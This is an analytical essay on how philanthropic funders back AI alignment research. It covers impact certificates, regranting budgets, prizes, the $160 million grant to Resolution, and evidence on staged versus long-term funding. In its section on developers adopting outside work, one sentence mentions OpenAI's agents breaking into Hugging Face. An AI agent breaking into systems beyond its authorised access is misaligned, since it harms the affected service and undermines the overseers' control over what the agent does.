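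An exit settles what a company was worth, frees money for new investments and gives more capital to investors who chose well. Even a successful grant does none of this. Nine years after a reviewer's praise for logical induction helped MIRI win $3.75 million, researchers can still disagree about whether the work helps with alignment, and nobody loses money by being wrong.

A successful grant also uses up as much of a donor's money as a failed one. *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* describes giving researchers about $14,000 to $20,000 each for a trial year. The grantmaker hopes to sell credit for the successes, once a market for it exists, and spend the proceeds on more grants. Without that market, choosing grants well doesn't make a small funder's money last any longer.

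Choosing well also doesn't bring a funder a larger budget. Dustin Moskovitz can give more than almost any other alignment donor because he co-founded Facebook, which is little evidence of how well he judges research agendas. Manifund complains that making a great early donation does too little to increase a donor's influence. Other donors can still follow someone with a good record, but they have to work out for themselves who has one.

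One advantage of doing without exits is that a philanthropist has no ten-year deadline like a venture fund's, and can support a theory for twenty years if it still looks promising.

### Losing more than the grant

Harrow's seed investor could not have lost more than $4 million. The ARM Fund pools donations to reduce risks from AI, and its *Our grantmaking process* points out that a bad grant can do harm beyond the money lost. The fund worries most about research that speeds up AI progress, leaving less time to prepare, and about work that makes a dangerous system look safe.

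In the earlier worked example, an agenda justified a $50 million scale-up once its chance of success reached 8.3%. Suppose one in ten of the bad agendas that a funder scales up does as much harm as a success does good, $600 million. The chance of success needed to justify a scale-up then doubles to 16.7%, and the average gain from staging falls from $16.25 million to $10.55 million. An agenda that passed the example's test, with a 30% chance of success, would still be worth funding, but one that had passed only a lenient test might not be.

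Staging limits this kind of harm when it grows with the size of the project, because most bad agendas never get past the seed grant. It doesn't protect against a team that discovers a cheaper way to train powerful models and publishes it in its first year. The funder has to consider that danger before making even a small grant.

The ARM Fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves those whose average exceeds a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3. If two managers give a proposal +5 and a third gives it −5, the average is 1.7 and the fund turns it down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's system, by contrast, favours projects that excite one recommender. This approach suits a proposal whose critics think it will achieve nothing, but is riskier when they think it will do damage.

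### The 53-fold return on Timaeus

Manifund has estimated what its regrantors' early support for Timaeus would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up. About half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus, but Manifund acknowledges that Irving may deserve much of the credit for Resolution's $160 million grant, so it attributes only 20%, or $32 million, to Timaeus. That is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that rate of return, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million.

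The 20% is a guess, and the answer moves in proportion to it.

| Share of Resolution's grant credited to Timaeus | Amount credited | Multiple of the money raised in 2023 | Implied value of the first $143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8m | 13 | $1.9m |
| 20% | $32m | 53 | $7.6m |
| 50% | $80m | 133 | $19m |

Manifund notes that $7.6 million would more than repay the $5.2 million it has budgeted for regranting to date. That holds if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit.

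Manifund states two further assumptions. It treats all the donations in a year as a single funding round, which probably understates the regrantors' return, since an investor in August would have paid less than one in the autumn. It also assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same share every year. This lets Manifund compare the sums raised as though they were valuations, but it ignores dilution. If each year's donors had bought 20% of the organisation, the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have cut the first donors' share by about half, and their stake would be worth $3.9 million. Start-ups usually sell smaller shares in later rounds, which would raise that figure.

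A deeper problem is that the size of a grant reflects the work's cost as well as its quality. Resolution wants to hire many people and use a lot of computing power. An equally promising group of theorists who needed only salaries would have received far less, and by Manifund's method the theorists' first donors would seem to have chosen worse.

Even if every assumption were correct, the 53-fold return would be a mark-up based on how strongly a later funder, Coefficient Giving, believed in Resolution's future. That belief could turn out to be mistaken. Harrow's Series A investors bought the same kind of share that the seed investor already held, so the price they paid also applied to the seed investor's shares. Coefficient Giving paid for work that Resolution has yet to do, and acquired nothing that the regrantors own. Manifund's estimate starts from that later grant, whereas the DIV estimate,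 for all its uncertainties, started from fewer road accidents and more productive tea pickers.

The figure is still useful for judging regrantors, because it shows that they found a team almost three years before its work attracted a very large grant. Manifund concludes that the timing of a donation can matter more than the choice of organisation, and considers the first donation to the training programme MATS worth orders of magnitude more than an extra donation today. If Manifund applied the same formula to all its regrants, including those to groups that never raised money again, it could see which regrantors tend to anticipate larger funders. This skill saves good teams time, but a regrantor could have it without being any better than Coefficient Giving at telling which research will make AI safer.

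### Selling the credit for a success

Impact certificates are meant to create the missing sale. The founders of a charitable project divide the credit for it into shares and sell some to investors to pay for the work. If the project succeeds, a philanthropist buys the shares. Manifund's *Impact certificates* gives the example of an investor, Ivan, who pays $3,000 for half the credit for a model that forecasts pandemics. The model works, a foundation values the whole project at $18,000, and Ivan sells his half for $9,000. For legal reasons, he can spend the $6,000 profit only on charity.

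The foundation in this example practises retrospective funding, which means it pays for what a project has achieved instead of what it might achieve. This should be easier, because the foundation only has to recognise success after it has happened. Investors make the predictions and lose their own money when they are wrong.

Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten and the prediction-market company Manifold tried this in 2023 with small projects related to forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* reports that investors put $33,220 into 18 projects, knowing that Alexander had promised to spend at least $20,000 on the successes. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and the median valuations totalled $21,125. The organisers then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked. This brought the total to about $31,000, some of which was for founders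 who had kept shares. Three of the 18 projects made a profit for their investors.

The best investment was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. An investor had bought all the credit for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500, a 25-fold return. Alexander knew what had happened (60 students had come instead of the expected ten) but couldn't say within a factor of ten what the course was worth. By one line of reasoning, in which a few students went on to give large sums to charity or do useful work, it might have been worth $100,000. An alignment result would raise the same difficulty with far more money at stake.

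Another project, which aimed to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India, was unfinished when the six months were up. Four judges gave it low valuations, while the fifth recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects combined. Alexander used the median and offered $1,000. He regretted having to guess about the future again, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. He let the founder and main investor choose between the $1,000 and a later valuation of up to $10,000. Almost every alignment agenda would also be unfinished when its early backers wanted their money.

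Alexander rated the trial four out of ten. The investors spent the most, $8,000, on a project the judges valued little, and spent nothing on a forecasting news site that the judges valued at $6,000. He also thought the market was too artificial to show much, because it had only one buyer, whose budget was small, and every sale had a fixed date.

A larger attempt followed in 2024. Alexander and his judges had awarded $1.35 million in direct grants to 33 projects, according to Manifund. Applicants they had not funded could offer certificates to investors, so the market began with projects that one set of experts had passed over. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* (2024) names four philanthropic funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, that had "expressed interest" in paying for successes. Another Manifund announcement added a fifth, put their combined giving at $5 million to $33 million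 a year, and said prizes would follow a year later. An expression of interest does not commit a funder to any sum, and an investor who thinks a $10,000 prize is half as likely to be paid as the organisers hope will value it at half as much.

*What happened to impact markets?*, a 2026 retrospective by one of Manifund's founders, concludes that the plan to prove impact markets through small trials "didn't pan out". Pricing a small project takes too much scarce expertise and coordination to be worthwhile when only a few thousand dollars are involved. The founder still thinks impact markets are the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. But nobody signed up for a session he proposed on their future at a conference whose speakers included some of the idea's best-known supporters.

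Certificates have another weakness in a field where grants can do harm, because their price cannot fall below zero. For example, an agenda with a 20% chance of doing $100 million of good and a 20% chance of doing $200 million of harm has an expected value to the world of minus $20 million. But if a philanthropist will pay the full value of any success, its certificates are worth $20 million on average to investors, who lose no more if the agenda does harm than if it simply fails. The philanthropist could refuse to reward projects that had been too dangerous to attempt, but would then have to judge the risks as they appeared at the start, which retrospective funding was meant to avoid.

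### Refilling the early funder's budget

Some alignment funders now reward early backers without creating anything to trade. Through *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people, called speculators, budgets for recommending quick grants. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million, all of it from Jaan Tallinn. Speculators never own this money, but they get larger budgets if their grants are judged valuable in the fund's next full round.

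The fund gives the example of Alice, who starts with $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for an institute. In the next round, Tallinn's advisers estimate that this money did as much good as $33,000 of the best spending in the round. Tallinn decides how much to spend on refilling budgets overall. If he adds three dollars for each dollar of that estimate, Alice gets $99,000 and ends with $249,000. If he adds only one, she ends with $183,000, even though her grant was just as good.

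This recycles money and gives more of it to people whose choices impress the advisers. The next round may come within months, long before anyone knows what the research achieved, so the advisers can't tell whether those choices were right. They are judging an agenda's prospects, as Alice did, though with more information. The program also limits how much one great choice can earn. No dollar can count for more than the best dollar in the round, so in this example Alice could get back at most $150,000 for her $50,000. That would pay for only two failures of the same size, whereas Sequoia's 320-fold return on Google could pay for hundreds.

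*Lightcone Commons* uses a simpler rule. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 between rounds and the next round awards it more, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into the grantor's budget. The platform also encourages donors to enlarge the budgets of grantors who made especially good choices, and to repay part of a grant to a project that just missed being funded.

Manifund (2026) also posted its Timaeus estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a reader commenting on the estimate proposed a similar arrangement between separate organisations. If a small fund gave a team $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later awarded it $500,000, Coefficient Giving would use $50,000 of that to repay the small fund. The small fund would then seek out teams that Coefficient Giving was likely to support and pay them sooner, rather than holding back in the hope that another funder would pay. A fund that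 recovered 60% of what it gave, and kept granting the recovered money, could make $2.5 million of grants from an initial $1 million.

Repaying small funders at cost, though, favours safe choices. Suppose a small funder can back a conventional agenda with an 80% chance of later winning a large grant, or an unusual one with a 10% chance. The conventional agenda returns 80 cents on the dollar on average, and the unusual one returns 10 cents. To make them equally attractive, the larger funder would have to repay eight times as much for the unusual agenda when it succeeded. A real exit makes this adjustment automatically, because an investor can buy a large share of an unpopular company for very little.

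### Prizes, and who would pay them

With a prize, a funder names a result and promises to pay whoever achieves it. Investors could finance a team in return for a share of the winnings. The milestone sheets for interpretability and theory agendas could serve as the prize's rules.

A prize has to be much larger than the cost of one attempt. In the worked example, a seed grant costs $1 million and 13.5% of agendas pass the test, so investors would need a prize of at least $7.4 million to break even. The funder would pay about as much on average as it would by making the seed grants itself, but the investors would choose the teams and bear the risk. About 70% of the prize money would still go to agendas that don't work at full scale. The funder could avoid this by awarding the prize only after a successful scale-up, but investors would then have to finance the scale-up too. Only one agenda in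 25 would pass the test and then succeed, and the prize would have to be about $194 million. That is still less than the $600 million a success is worth, so a funder with enough money should be willing to offer it.

Someone would then have to recognise the success. A funder could pay for a tool that finds planted faults in today's models, but the tool might fail on more capable ones. The only conclusive test of an alignment method may be whether very powerful systems turn out to be safe. *What happened to impact markets?* half-jokingly expects the final buyer of impact to be God, or a future superintelligence that is aligned with people. Such a superintelligence could have excellent judgement, but it would exist only if alignment had gone well. It would still have to divide the credit among hundreds of agendas whose supporters all thought they had helped.

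The buyer also needs a reason to pay. Once a method has succeeded, everyone can use it, so a buyer with a limited budget would do more good by funding new work. Paying for the old work makes sense only because it encourages investors to take the next risk, and they will take it only if they trust the buyer to keep paying. A written contract with money set aside would convince them more than a list of interested philanthropies would.

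*What happened to impact markets?* suggests that founders could get most of the same benefits by starting ordinary companies or public benefit corporations. Charitable funders could buy shares in these companies or commit to buying a result as customers. Company law already defines who owns what, and a funder that held shares would receive cash if the company were sold. However, most well-known alignment groups are nonprofits, and for them it is still unclear who would buy.

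### When a developer or a merger takes over

When an AI developer adopts a group's work, the group's funders get an outside judgement of it, which is part of what an exit provides. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave Redwood's funders evidence about its work that their own reviews could not. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, quotes Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, as saying that its early bets on AI safety "have aged really well". He was judging his own organisation's grants, so OpenAI's choice is better evidence.

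But adoption returns no money to the donors who paid for the first version, and the developer usually sets no price on the work. Investors in a start-up receive something when a large company buys it mainly to employ its staff, but a nonprofit's funders receive nothing when an AI company hires its best researchers, and they may also lose the research agenda they were paying for. They can still count the hiring as a success if the researchers continue the same work with better access to advanced models.

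A funder can learn something different from a merger. Irving and his colleagues from the AI Security Institute could have started an organisation without Timaeus, so their decision to merge with it suggests that they thought well of its people. If both sides had been companies, their owners would have had to agree how to divide the shares in Resolution, and therefore how much Timaeus's contribution was worth. They would have argued over that estimate because they stood to lose from a bad one. The nonprofits could merge without agreeing on a value, so Manifund had to guess 20%.

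### The exits that pay for alignment research

The exits that finance alignment research are those of AI companies. Ransohoff argues in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) that hundreds of billions of dollars will soon become available for philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion in May 2026, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. According to Smith, Ransohoff puts the total at $370 billion. Berger explains that if donors spend a tenth of that each year, they will give nearly $40 billion, as much as four or five Gates Foundations. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) cites Ransohoff's range of $37 billion to $100 billion a year.

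Alignment would get only a small part of this, but that would be enough to transform the field. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct a few hundred million dollars a year to AI safety, and expects the total to pass $1 billion soon.

The projection could easily be wrong. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger says it depends on the valuations of two "potentially volatile companies". In the same discussion, the political theorist Rob Reich points out that wealthy people have typically given away 1% to 1.5% a year, far below the projected 10%. At 1.5%, $370 billion would yield about $5.6 billion a year. Reich also fears that donors will leave money in donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for giving the money to charities. Berger thinks this is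 a smaller problem, because such funds appear to pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average. Reich replies that many accounts could still pay out nothing. But he also thinks donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade might spend much faster than earlier philanthropists did.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 and closed at just over $97, on a day when worries about AI sent American share indexes to their lowest level in seven months. The $81.3 billion went to Anthropic, so its future donors must sell their own shares to raise cash. *‘An important barometer for investors’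 AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price. The OpenAI foundation's stake makes up more than half of the $370 billion in Ransohoff's projection, and OpenAI now plans to list in 2027, later than the projection assumed.

In September, Stan described independent scrutiny of advanced AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If those valuations fall, donors will have less to give, and an alignment group could lose its next grant whatever its research has shown. This financing risk is unusual because the funders' wealth depends on the industry whose dangers the research is meant to reduce.

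Suppose an agenda has passed several tests and has a 50% chance of success. A funder whose other grants produce $5 of value for every $1 spent will scale it up, because the agenda needs only a 42% chance to match those grants. After a crash, the funder has less money and can afford only its best grants, which produce $7 for every $1. The agenda now needs a 58% chance, so the funder turns it down, even though the researchers' results are as good as they were before the crash.

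The damage would depend on why prices fell. If AI had stopped improving, alignment research would be less urgent, and a smaller budget might be tolerable. If interest rates had risen, the research would be as urgent as before but harder to pay for. A serious accident, or new evidence that advanced systems were unsafe, could reduce the money available for alignment just as the need for it increased. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. If that happened, many potential donors to alignment research would lose their fortunes.

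The field has already seen a large donor's wealth disappear. Manifund began with a $500,000 grant from the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange had made possible. The fund closed because the exchange collapsed in November 2022, not because of the merits of its grants. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) notes that effective altruism, the philanthropic movement Bankman-Fried had championed, is still dealing with the consequences as it prepares for money from AI.

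Some funders are spending more now because they expect that money to arrive. EA Funds (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, citing expected growth in giving by Good Ventures and other funders. It called the increase a one-off surge so that charities would not count on as much every year. An alignment funder that makes more seed grants on the same expectation should tell the teams how much of the follow-on money it already holds in cash and how much depends on share prices.

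## When should a funder commit a large sum or a long term from the start?

Coefficient Giving confirmed its $160 million grant to Resolution in July 2026, six weeks after their first conversation. According to Pirate Wires (2026), the nonprofit had existed only since June, and Alexander Berger called the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". MIRI needed two rounds of review, in 2016 and 2017, to get $3.75 million from the same funder.

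Resolution describes $108 million of the grant as a base and says the other $52 million depends on a combination of successful hiring and computing needs. Both conditions concern Resolution's ability to use the money. The announcement does not name a theorem, experiment or tool that the researchers must produce to receive any of the money.

### What Resolution plans to do

AI companies mostly find out whether a model is aligned by testing it and correcting what goes wrong. Resolution's launch announcement describes a harder task, finding principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well under controlled conditions will also behave well outside them. Those reasons might come from a better science of how networks learn, which Timaeus studied, or from an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level given enough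 training and data. Resolution hopes to prove such a guarantee under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It does not expect to prove one for real neural networks.

The founders expect several fields to fill one another's gaps. In debate, a method Irving has worked on for years, AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can supervise them. Game theory might show that the debaters' best strategies are safe, but this is useless if training never leads them to those strategies. Learning theory could help predict whether it will. Timaeus's theory might show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for, and debate could help decide that.

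The plan also depends on automation. Irving told Reed (2026) on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. Resolution thinks that combining theory with experiments will help it catch false progress, because a mistaken idea would have to pass both tests. But Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time. Models are still worse than the best researchers at choosing which theorems and experiments to pursue, and bad choices are hard to catch.

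Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and argues for building one large organisation. Separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would have time for only a few exchanges if superintelligence arrives in a few years. AI companies may also refuse to share their strongest models with groups that lack expensive security, and a large organisation can spread that cost over many projects. Much of the rest of the budget would go on computing and on salaries well above the usual level for nonprofits.

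### A leap or a late round?

Coefficient Giving arguably skipped the early rounds with Resolution, which had produced nothing under its own name. Resolution's central claims were that these fields will help one another and that AI can speed up the work without multiplying its errors, and nobody had tested them on anything like this scale.

But the grant also resembles a late round, because others had already tested the people it funded. Funders had watched Timaeus for three years. Irving had led the teams that built DeepMind's first large language models, and Murfet had given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct Timaeus's research. Other founders came from the team that ran the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute announced that project's first 60 grants along with a total of £27 million in support. The two groups had also worked together before they merged.

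The founders' records are good evidence that they can do and manage research, but weak evidence that their new plan will work. Venture investors have similarly mixed evidence when successful founders start a second company, and Project Tailwind accounts for this by letting exceptional founders begin at its top step.

By Resolution's own plan, though, this is an early round. It hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if it could show that it was successfully exploring many lines of research in parallel. The $160 million may therefore be the seed grant for a scale-up of more than $1 billion. If so, Coefficient Giving should attach the research conditions missing from this grant to the next one, and write them before the results come in. "Successful exploration" is about as vague as the convincing argument that Open Philanthropy once wanted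 from MIRI. For a clearer test of automation, outside theorists could compare work that Resolution's researchers did with and without heavy use of AI, without being told which was which.

In the meantime, Resolution can stage its own spending. A few research directors will have wide freedom within their areas and report to Irving, who could expand one area and shrink another without asking the funder. ARPA-E's directors had powers similar to his and used them every quarter. But they judged teams they did not work for, while Irving will have to judge colleagues he recruited and a research area he helped create.

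### What waiting costs

Coefficient Giving has sped up its AI grantmaking in general. Its September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, reports that the funder was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, compared with $351 million in 2025. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The post names three other large grants.

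| Recipient | Amount | Period | What the funder had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m | Not announced | The founders' earlier work |
| An institute that Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw mathematicians into AI safety | $10m to begin with | Not announced | Tsimerman's mathematics, which won a Fields Medal |
| Redwood Research | Over $70m | Two years | Redwood's own research on controlling AI systems |
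| Epoch AI | $68m | Three years | Four years of earlier support |

A funder can decide quickly without committing a large sum. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation, faster than it approved Resolution's, but it called this an initial grant and did not commit any later funding.

The argument for also committing a large sum is that AI may advance too quickly for a series of grants. Coefficient Giving's post argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. A team that used the full period of Tailwind's first two grants would take 27 to 54 months to reach the top step, although it may apply sooner. Irving told Reed that superintelligence could arrive in two to three years.

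He also allowed that it might take 10 to 20 years, and the case for haste depends on the chance that superintelligence arrives between these forecasts. Suppose an agenda needs three years at full scale, and a seed grant would delay it by one. The agenda would be too late either way if superintelligence arrived in two years, and in time either way if it arrived in ten, so skipping the seed grant helps only if it arrives during the fourth year. Suppose the chance of arrival is 30% within the first three years and 15% in the fourth. The agenda then has a 70% chance of being in time if it is fully funded now and a 55% chance if it is funded in stages, so staging loses about a fifth of its value. In the earlier worked example, an agenda with a 20% chance of success would then be worth $70 million if the funder paid at once and about $62 million if it paid in stages. With a 5% chance of success,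 paying at once would still lose money.

A belief in very short timelines can also weaken the case for the research itself. Partly for that reason, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* generally gives higher priority to slowing or stopping the race to superintelligence than to technical safety work. Irving, however, argues for Resolution's broader programme on the grounds that even negative results might be useful before the deadline, because a proof that some alignment method faces a fundamental obstacle could persuade people to slow down or abandon an unsafe way of training.

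Some agendas also have a minimum useful size. If Resolution is right that the largest gains come from combining fields, a $1 million grant to one field would not test the idea, and a small team might fail where the full organisation would succeed. Suppose starting small lowered a good agenda's chance of passing the test in the worked example from 80% to 30%. With a starting chance of 20%, staging would be worth $28 million, far less than the $70 million from paying at once. A funder should not accept this argument too easily, because any team can claim that its idea works only at full scale. Resolution might have tested part of its claim with two fields and a dozen people, which is roughly what the collaboration between Timaeus and the institute had begun to do.

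Researchers with other offers may not wait for a second decision. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes a grantmaker at the organisation's main funder, Coefficient Giving, on two researchers who were leaving a major AI company. Both had other job offers, and the grantmaker, Catherine Brewer, thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them. But Coefficient Giving won them over with a seed grant, so the case supports quick decisions better than it supports large grants. A researcher who is giving up tenure or company shares may also want to know who will pay their salary in three years. The funder could meet that need by guaranteeing a few people's pay. For ten researchers at $500,000 a year, a two-year guarantee would cost at most $10 million, a sixteenth of Resolution's grant.

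### The cost of another review

Each extra round also takes time from the few dozen people who investigate AI safety grants. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2026 that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually be delayed by another year. Muehlhauser had a reason to stress the shortage because he was advertising for staff, but his figures allow a rough estimate of how much grantmaking a review delays.

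At that rate, a grantmaker moves about $650,000 to $2.2 million each working week, so a two-week review delays $1.3 million to $4.3 million in other grants. If those grants produce $5 of value for every $1 spent, and lose a tenth of that value by waiting a year, the delay loses roughly $0.7 million to $2.2 million of value. That could exceed a $1 million seed grant, but it is small compared with a $50 million scale-up. The shortage of grantmakers is therefore a good reason to avoid a string of small renewals, but not to skip a careful review before a very large grant.

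The shortage also creates a kind of financing risk. Muehlhauser explained in the comments that good organisations can lack money because they are waiting in a queue for renewal, or because Coefficient Giving funded them recently and cannot reinvestigate every grantee every few months. A team with excellent seed results could lose its researchers while waiting for a follow-on grant, even though the funder has plenty of money.

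One commenter, who had been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that reviews have to take so much staff time. The fund's recommenders spend a month or two on a round and direct millions of dollars using common-sense judgments. The commenter argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving could do the same, or the fund is doing harm and should stop. Muehlhauser replied that he sometimes knew things about the fund's grantees that made him less keen on them, and that much of his team's time went into creating organisations that nobody had yet proposed. Both could be right, since a light review may be enough to keep a known team at its present size, while a tenfold increase deserves a slower one.

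### What a large commitment gives up

A funder who pays at once learns the same things as one who pays in stages, but only after making the commitment. In the worked example, this difference in timing stopped mattering once the starting chance of success exceeded about 28%. Resolution's founders do not claim high confidence in any single approach. A portfolio of ten independent approaches with a 5% chance each would have a 40% chance of at least one success, so a funder could have much more confidence in the portfolio than in any one approach. But if the approaches all need automated research to work, they are not independent and could all fail together.

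Large organisations are also hard to shrink. Suppose a research group employs 60 people at an average cost of $400,000 a year. Its payroll is $24 million, and giving everyone six months' pay on closing would cost $12 million. The human difficulty is greater than the financial one, because people will have moved to Berkeley or left other careers. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at first, so a decision not to renew could close the organisation. Coefficient Giving's staff would have to make that decision about the grant their chief executive had publicly called their biggest of its kind.

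Resolution also identifies a harm to other groups, which is that it may hire some of the scarce experienced researchers who could help found new organisations. It has no plans to train people who still need substantial mentorship. It hopes to reduce the harm by publishing openly, sharing its tools and passing some of its grant on to outside researchers. But a large commitment to one organisation can still mean that nobody starts another to pursue a rival agenda, and no evaluation of the grant will show that loss.

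Money for computing is easier to withhold than money for salaries. Resolution needs a lot of computing power mainly because it expects AI to do much of the research, and this expectation is one of its least tested claims. Coefficient Giving could have promised the researchers their salaries and decided later whether to release the $52 million, based on evidence that automation was producing sound results.

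### Do frequent reviews make researchers cautious?

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought that the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. They approved the grant and advised him to drop the third project. Most researchers in his position would probably have taken the advice, but Capecchi put nearly all his effort into that project, knowing that he would lose his funding if he had no strong evidence by the next review. When he applied for renewal in 1984 with results, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

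Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models the choice such researchers face. A person works for two periods and succeeds or fails in each. The conventional method has a known chance of success, p. The new method's chance is unknown. Its expected value, q, is lower than p, but after one success the estimate rises to r, which is higher than p. Someone who explores tries the new method first, keeps it after a success and returns to the conventional one after a failure. Exploring produces more successes on average if

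q ≥ p − p(r − p) / (1 + r − p).

Suppose p is 50% and r is 80%. Exploring is then worthwhile if q is at least 38.5%. A new method with a 40% chance of success is worth trying because it gives 1.02 expected successes over the two periods, compared with 1.00 from the conventional method. But if the funder renews only those who succeed in the first period, a researcher has a 50% chance of renewal with the conventional method and 40% with the new one. The researcher will choose the conventional method, and the funder can expect fewer successes.

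Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Someone who succeeds only later should earn more than someone who succeeds only at first. Early success is a poor sign of exploration, since the conventional method succeeds more often at first. He also finds that people need prompt feedback and a funder who commits to the long term, which includes promising not to dismiss them after an early failure that might otherwise justify dismissal.

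This appears to contradict the case for staging, which depends on a funder's willingness to stop, but Manso found that the threat of dismissal can either help or hinder exploration. It discourages people from neglecting their work but also pushes them towards conventional methods, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. A promise of patience can also make researchers bolder, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf pointed out that it can make funders more timid.

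### Long support for biologists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested these ideas on American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, appoints investigators, usually for five years, and lets them change direction freely. NIH grants typically last three to five years and pay for specified projects. The two differ most in what happens when the term ends. At HHMI's first review, a scientist's recent achievements did not significantly affect the chance of renewal, though they did at the second. About 15% of investigators lost their appointments at the first review, and 28% of those remaining lost theirs at the second. Those who left got two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

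The study compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mainly on grants from NIH and elsewhere. The investigators were already ahead when they were appointed, so Azoulay and colleagues dropped scientists without a good match in the other group, gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the investigators, and compared how each group's output changed.

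| Measure | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most cited 5% | 55% more |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 97% more |
| Papers less cited than any the scientist had published before | 35% more |

The HHMI investigators had more great successes and more flops, as one would expect of people taking larger risks. They also used newer keywords and moved further from their earlier topics. The increase in flops is especially useful evidence because it would be hard to explain if HHMI had merely picked scientists who were about to do well.

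Selection could still explain some of the effect, since HHMI's judges may be good at spotting people who are ready to try something new. The investigators also had larger budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues therefore do not present their results as a criticism of NIH, and they doubt that HHMI's approach could easily be extended to many more scientists. HHMI also looked for people who had already made a major discovery, so the study is much better evidence for long commitments to researchers with strong records, such as Resolution's founders, than for long commitments to first-time teams.

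The timing of the effect matters most for an alignment funder. The two groups performed about equally well for three years after the appointments, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who compared them after an 18-month grant, or even after three years, would have concluded that the freedom had achieved nothing. The most common reason for making large commitments now is that superintelligence may arrive in two to three years. If it does, benefits that take four or five years to appear will come too late, so the best evidence for long commitments does little to support large ones made for that reason.

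A funder can tolerate early failure without giving up staging if it separates the decision to renew from the decision to scale up. A team that tried something difficult, did it well and failed could get a second seed grant of the same size, while only a team with good results would get ten or fifty times as much. In the worked example, 86.5% of agendas fail the test. Giving each of them another $1 million would reduce staging's average gain from $16.25 million to about $15.4 million, even if none of them recovered. That small loss is worthwhile if it persuades researchers to propose bolder work. Venture capitalists can be similarly patient. Manso cites a study by Tian and Wang, who found that companies were more innovative if their venture investors tolerated failure.

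### Ambition and its costs

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Braun wrote on the forum LessWrong that he wished typical researchers in the field chose much more ambitious problems, and that jobs and funding both discouraged them from doing so. He later explained that ambitious proposals are hard to judge because they rarely have good short-term milestones, and that he was not claiming grantmakers could easily fix this.

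One commenter accepted the point about jobs but not the one about funding, and questioned whether the field needed more ambition. They thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, had probably been bad for AI safety overall because the people working on it could have done something more useful. The commenter also thought its ambitious mood had made the research worse by encouraging careless claims of progress. But they were glad the Alignment Research Center had attempted its own ambitious theoretical work, so they objected to particular agendas rather than to ambition in general. Braun, by contrast, counted some mechanistic interpretability among the ambitious work that had been worth trying.

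A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said the organization had made about $40 million in grants over the previous year for technical work that used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends in total, and it evidently excludes Resolution's grant, which is four times as large. The grantmaker did not think these figures settled the argument about incentives, and wanted to spend more.

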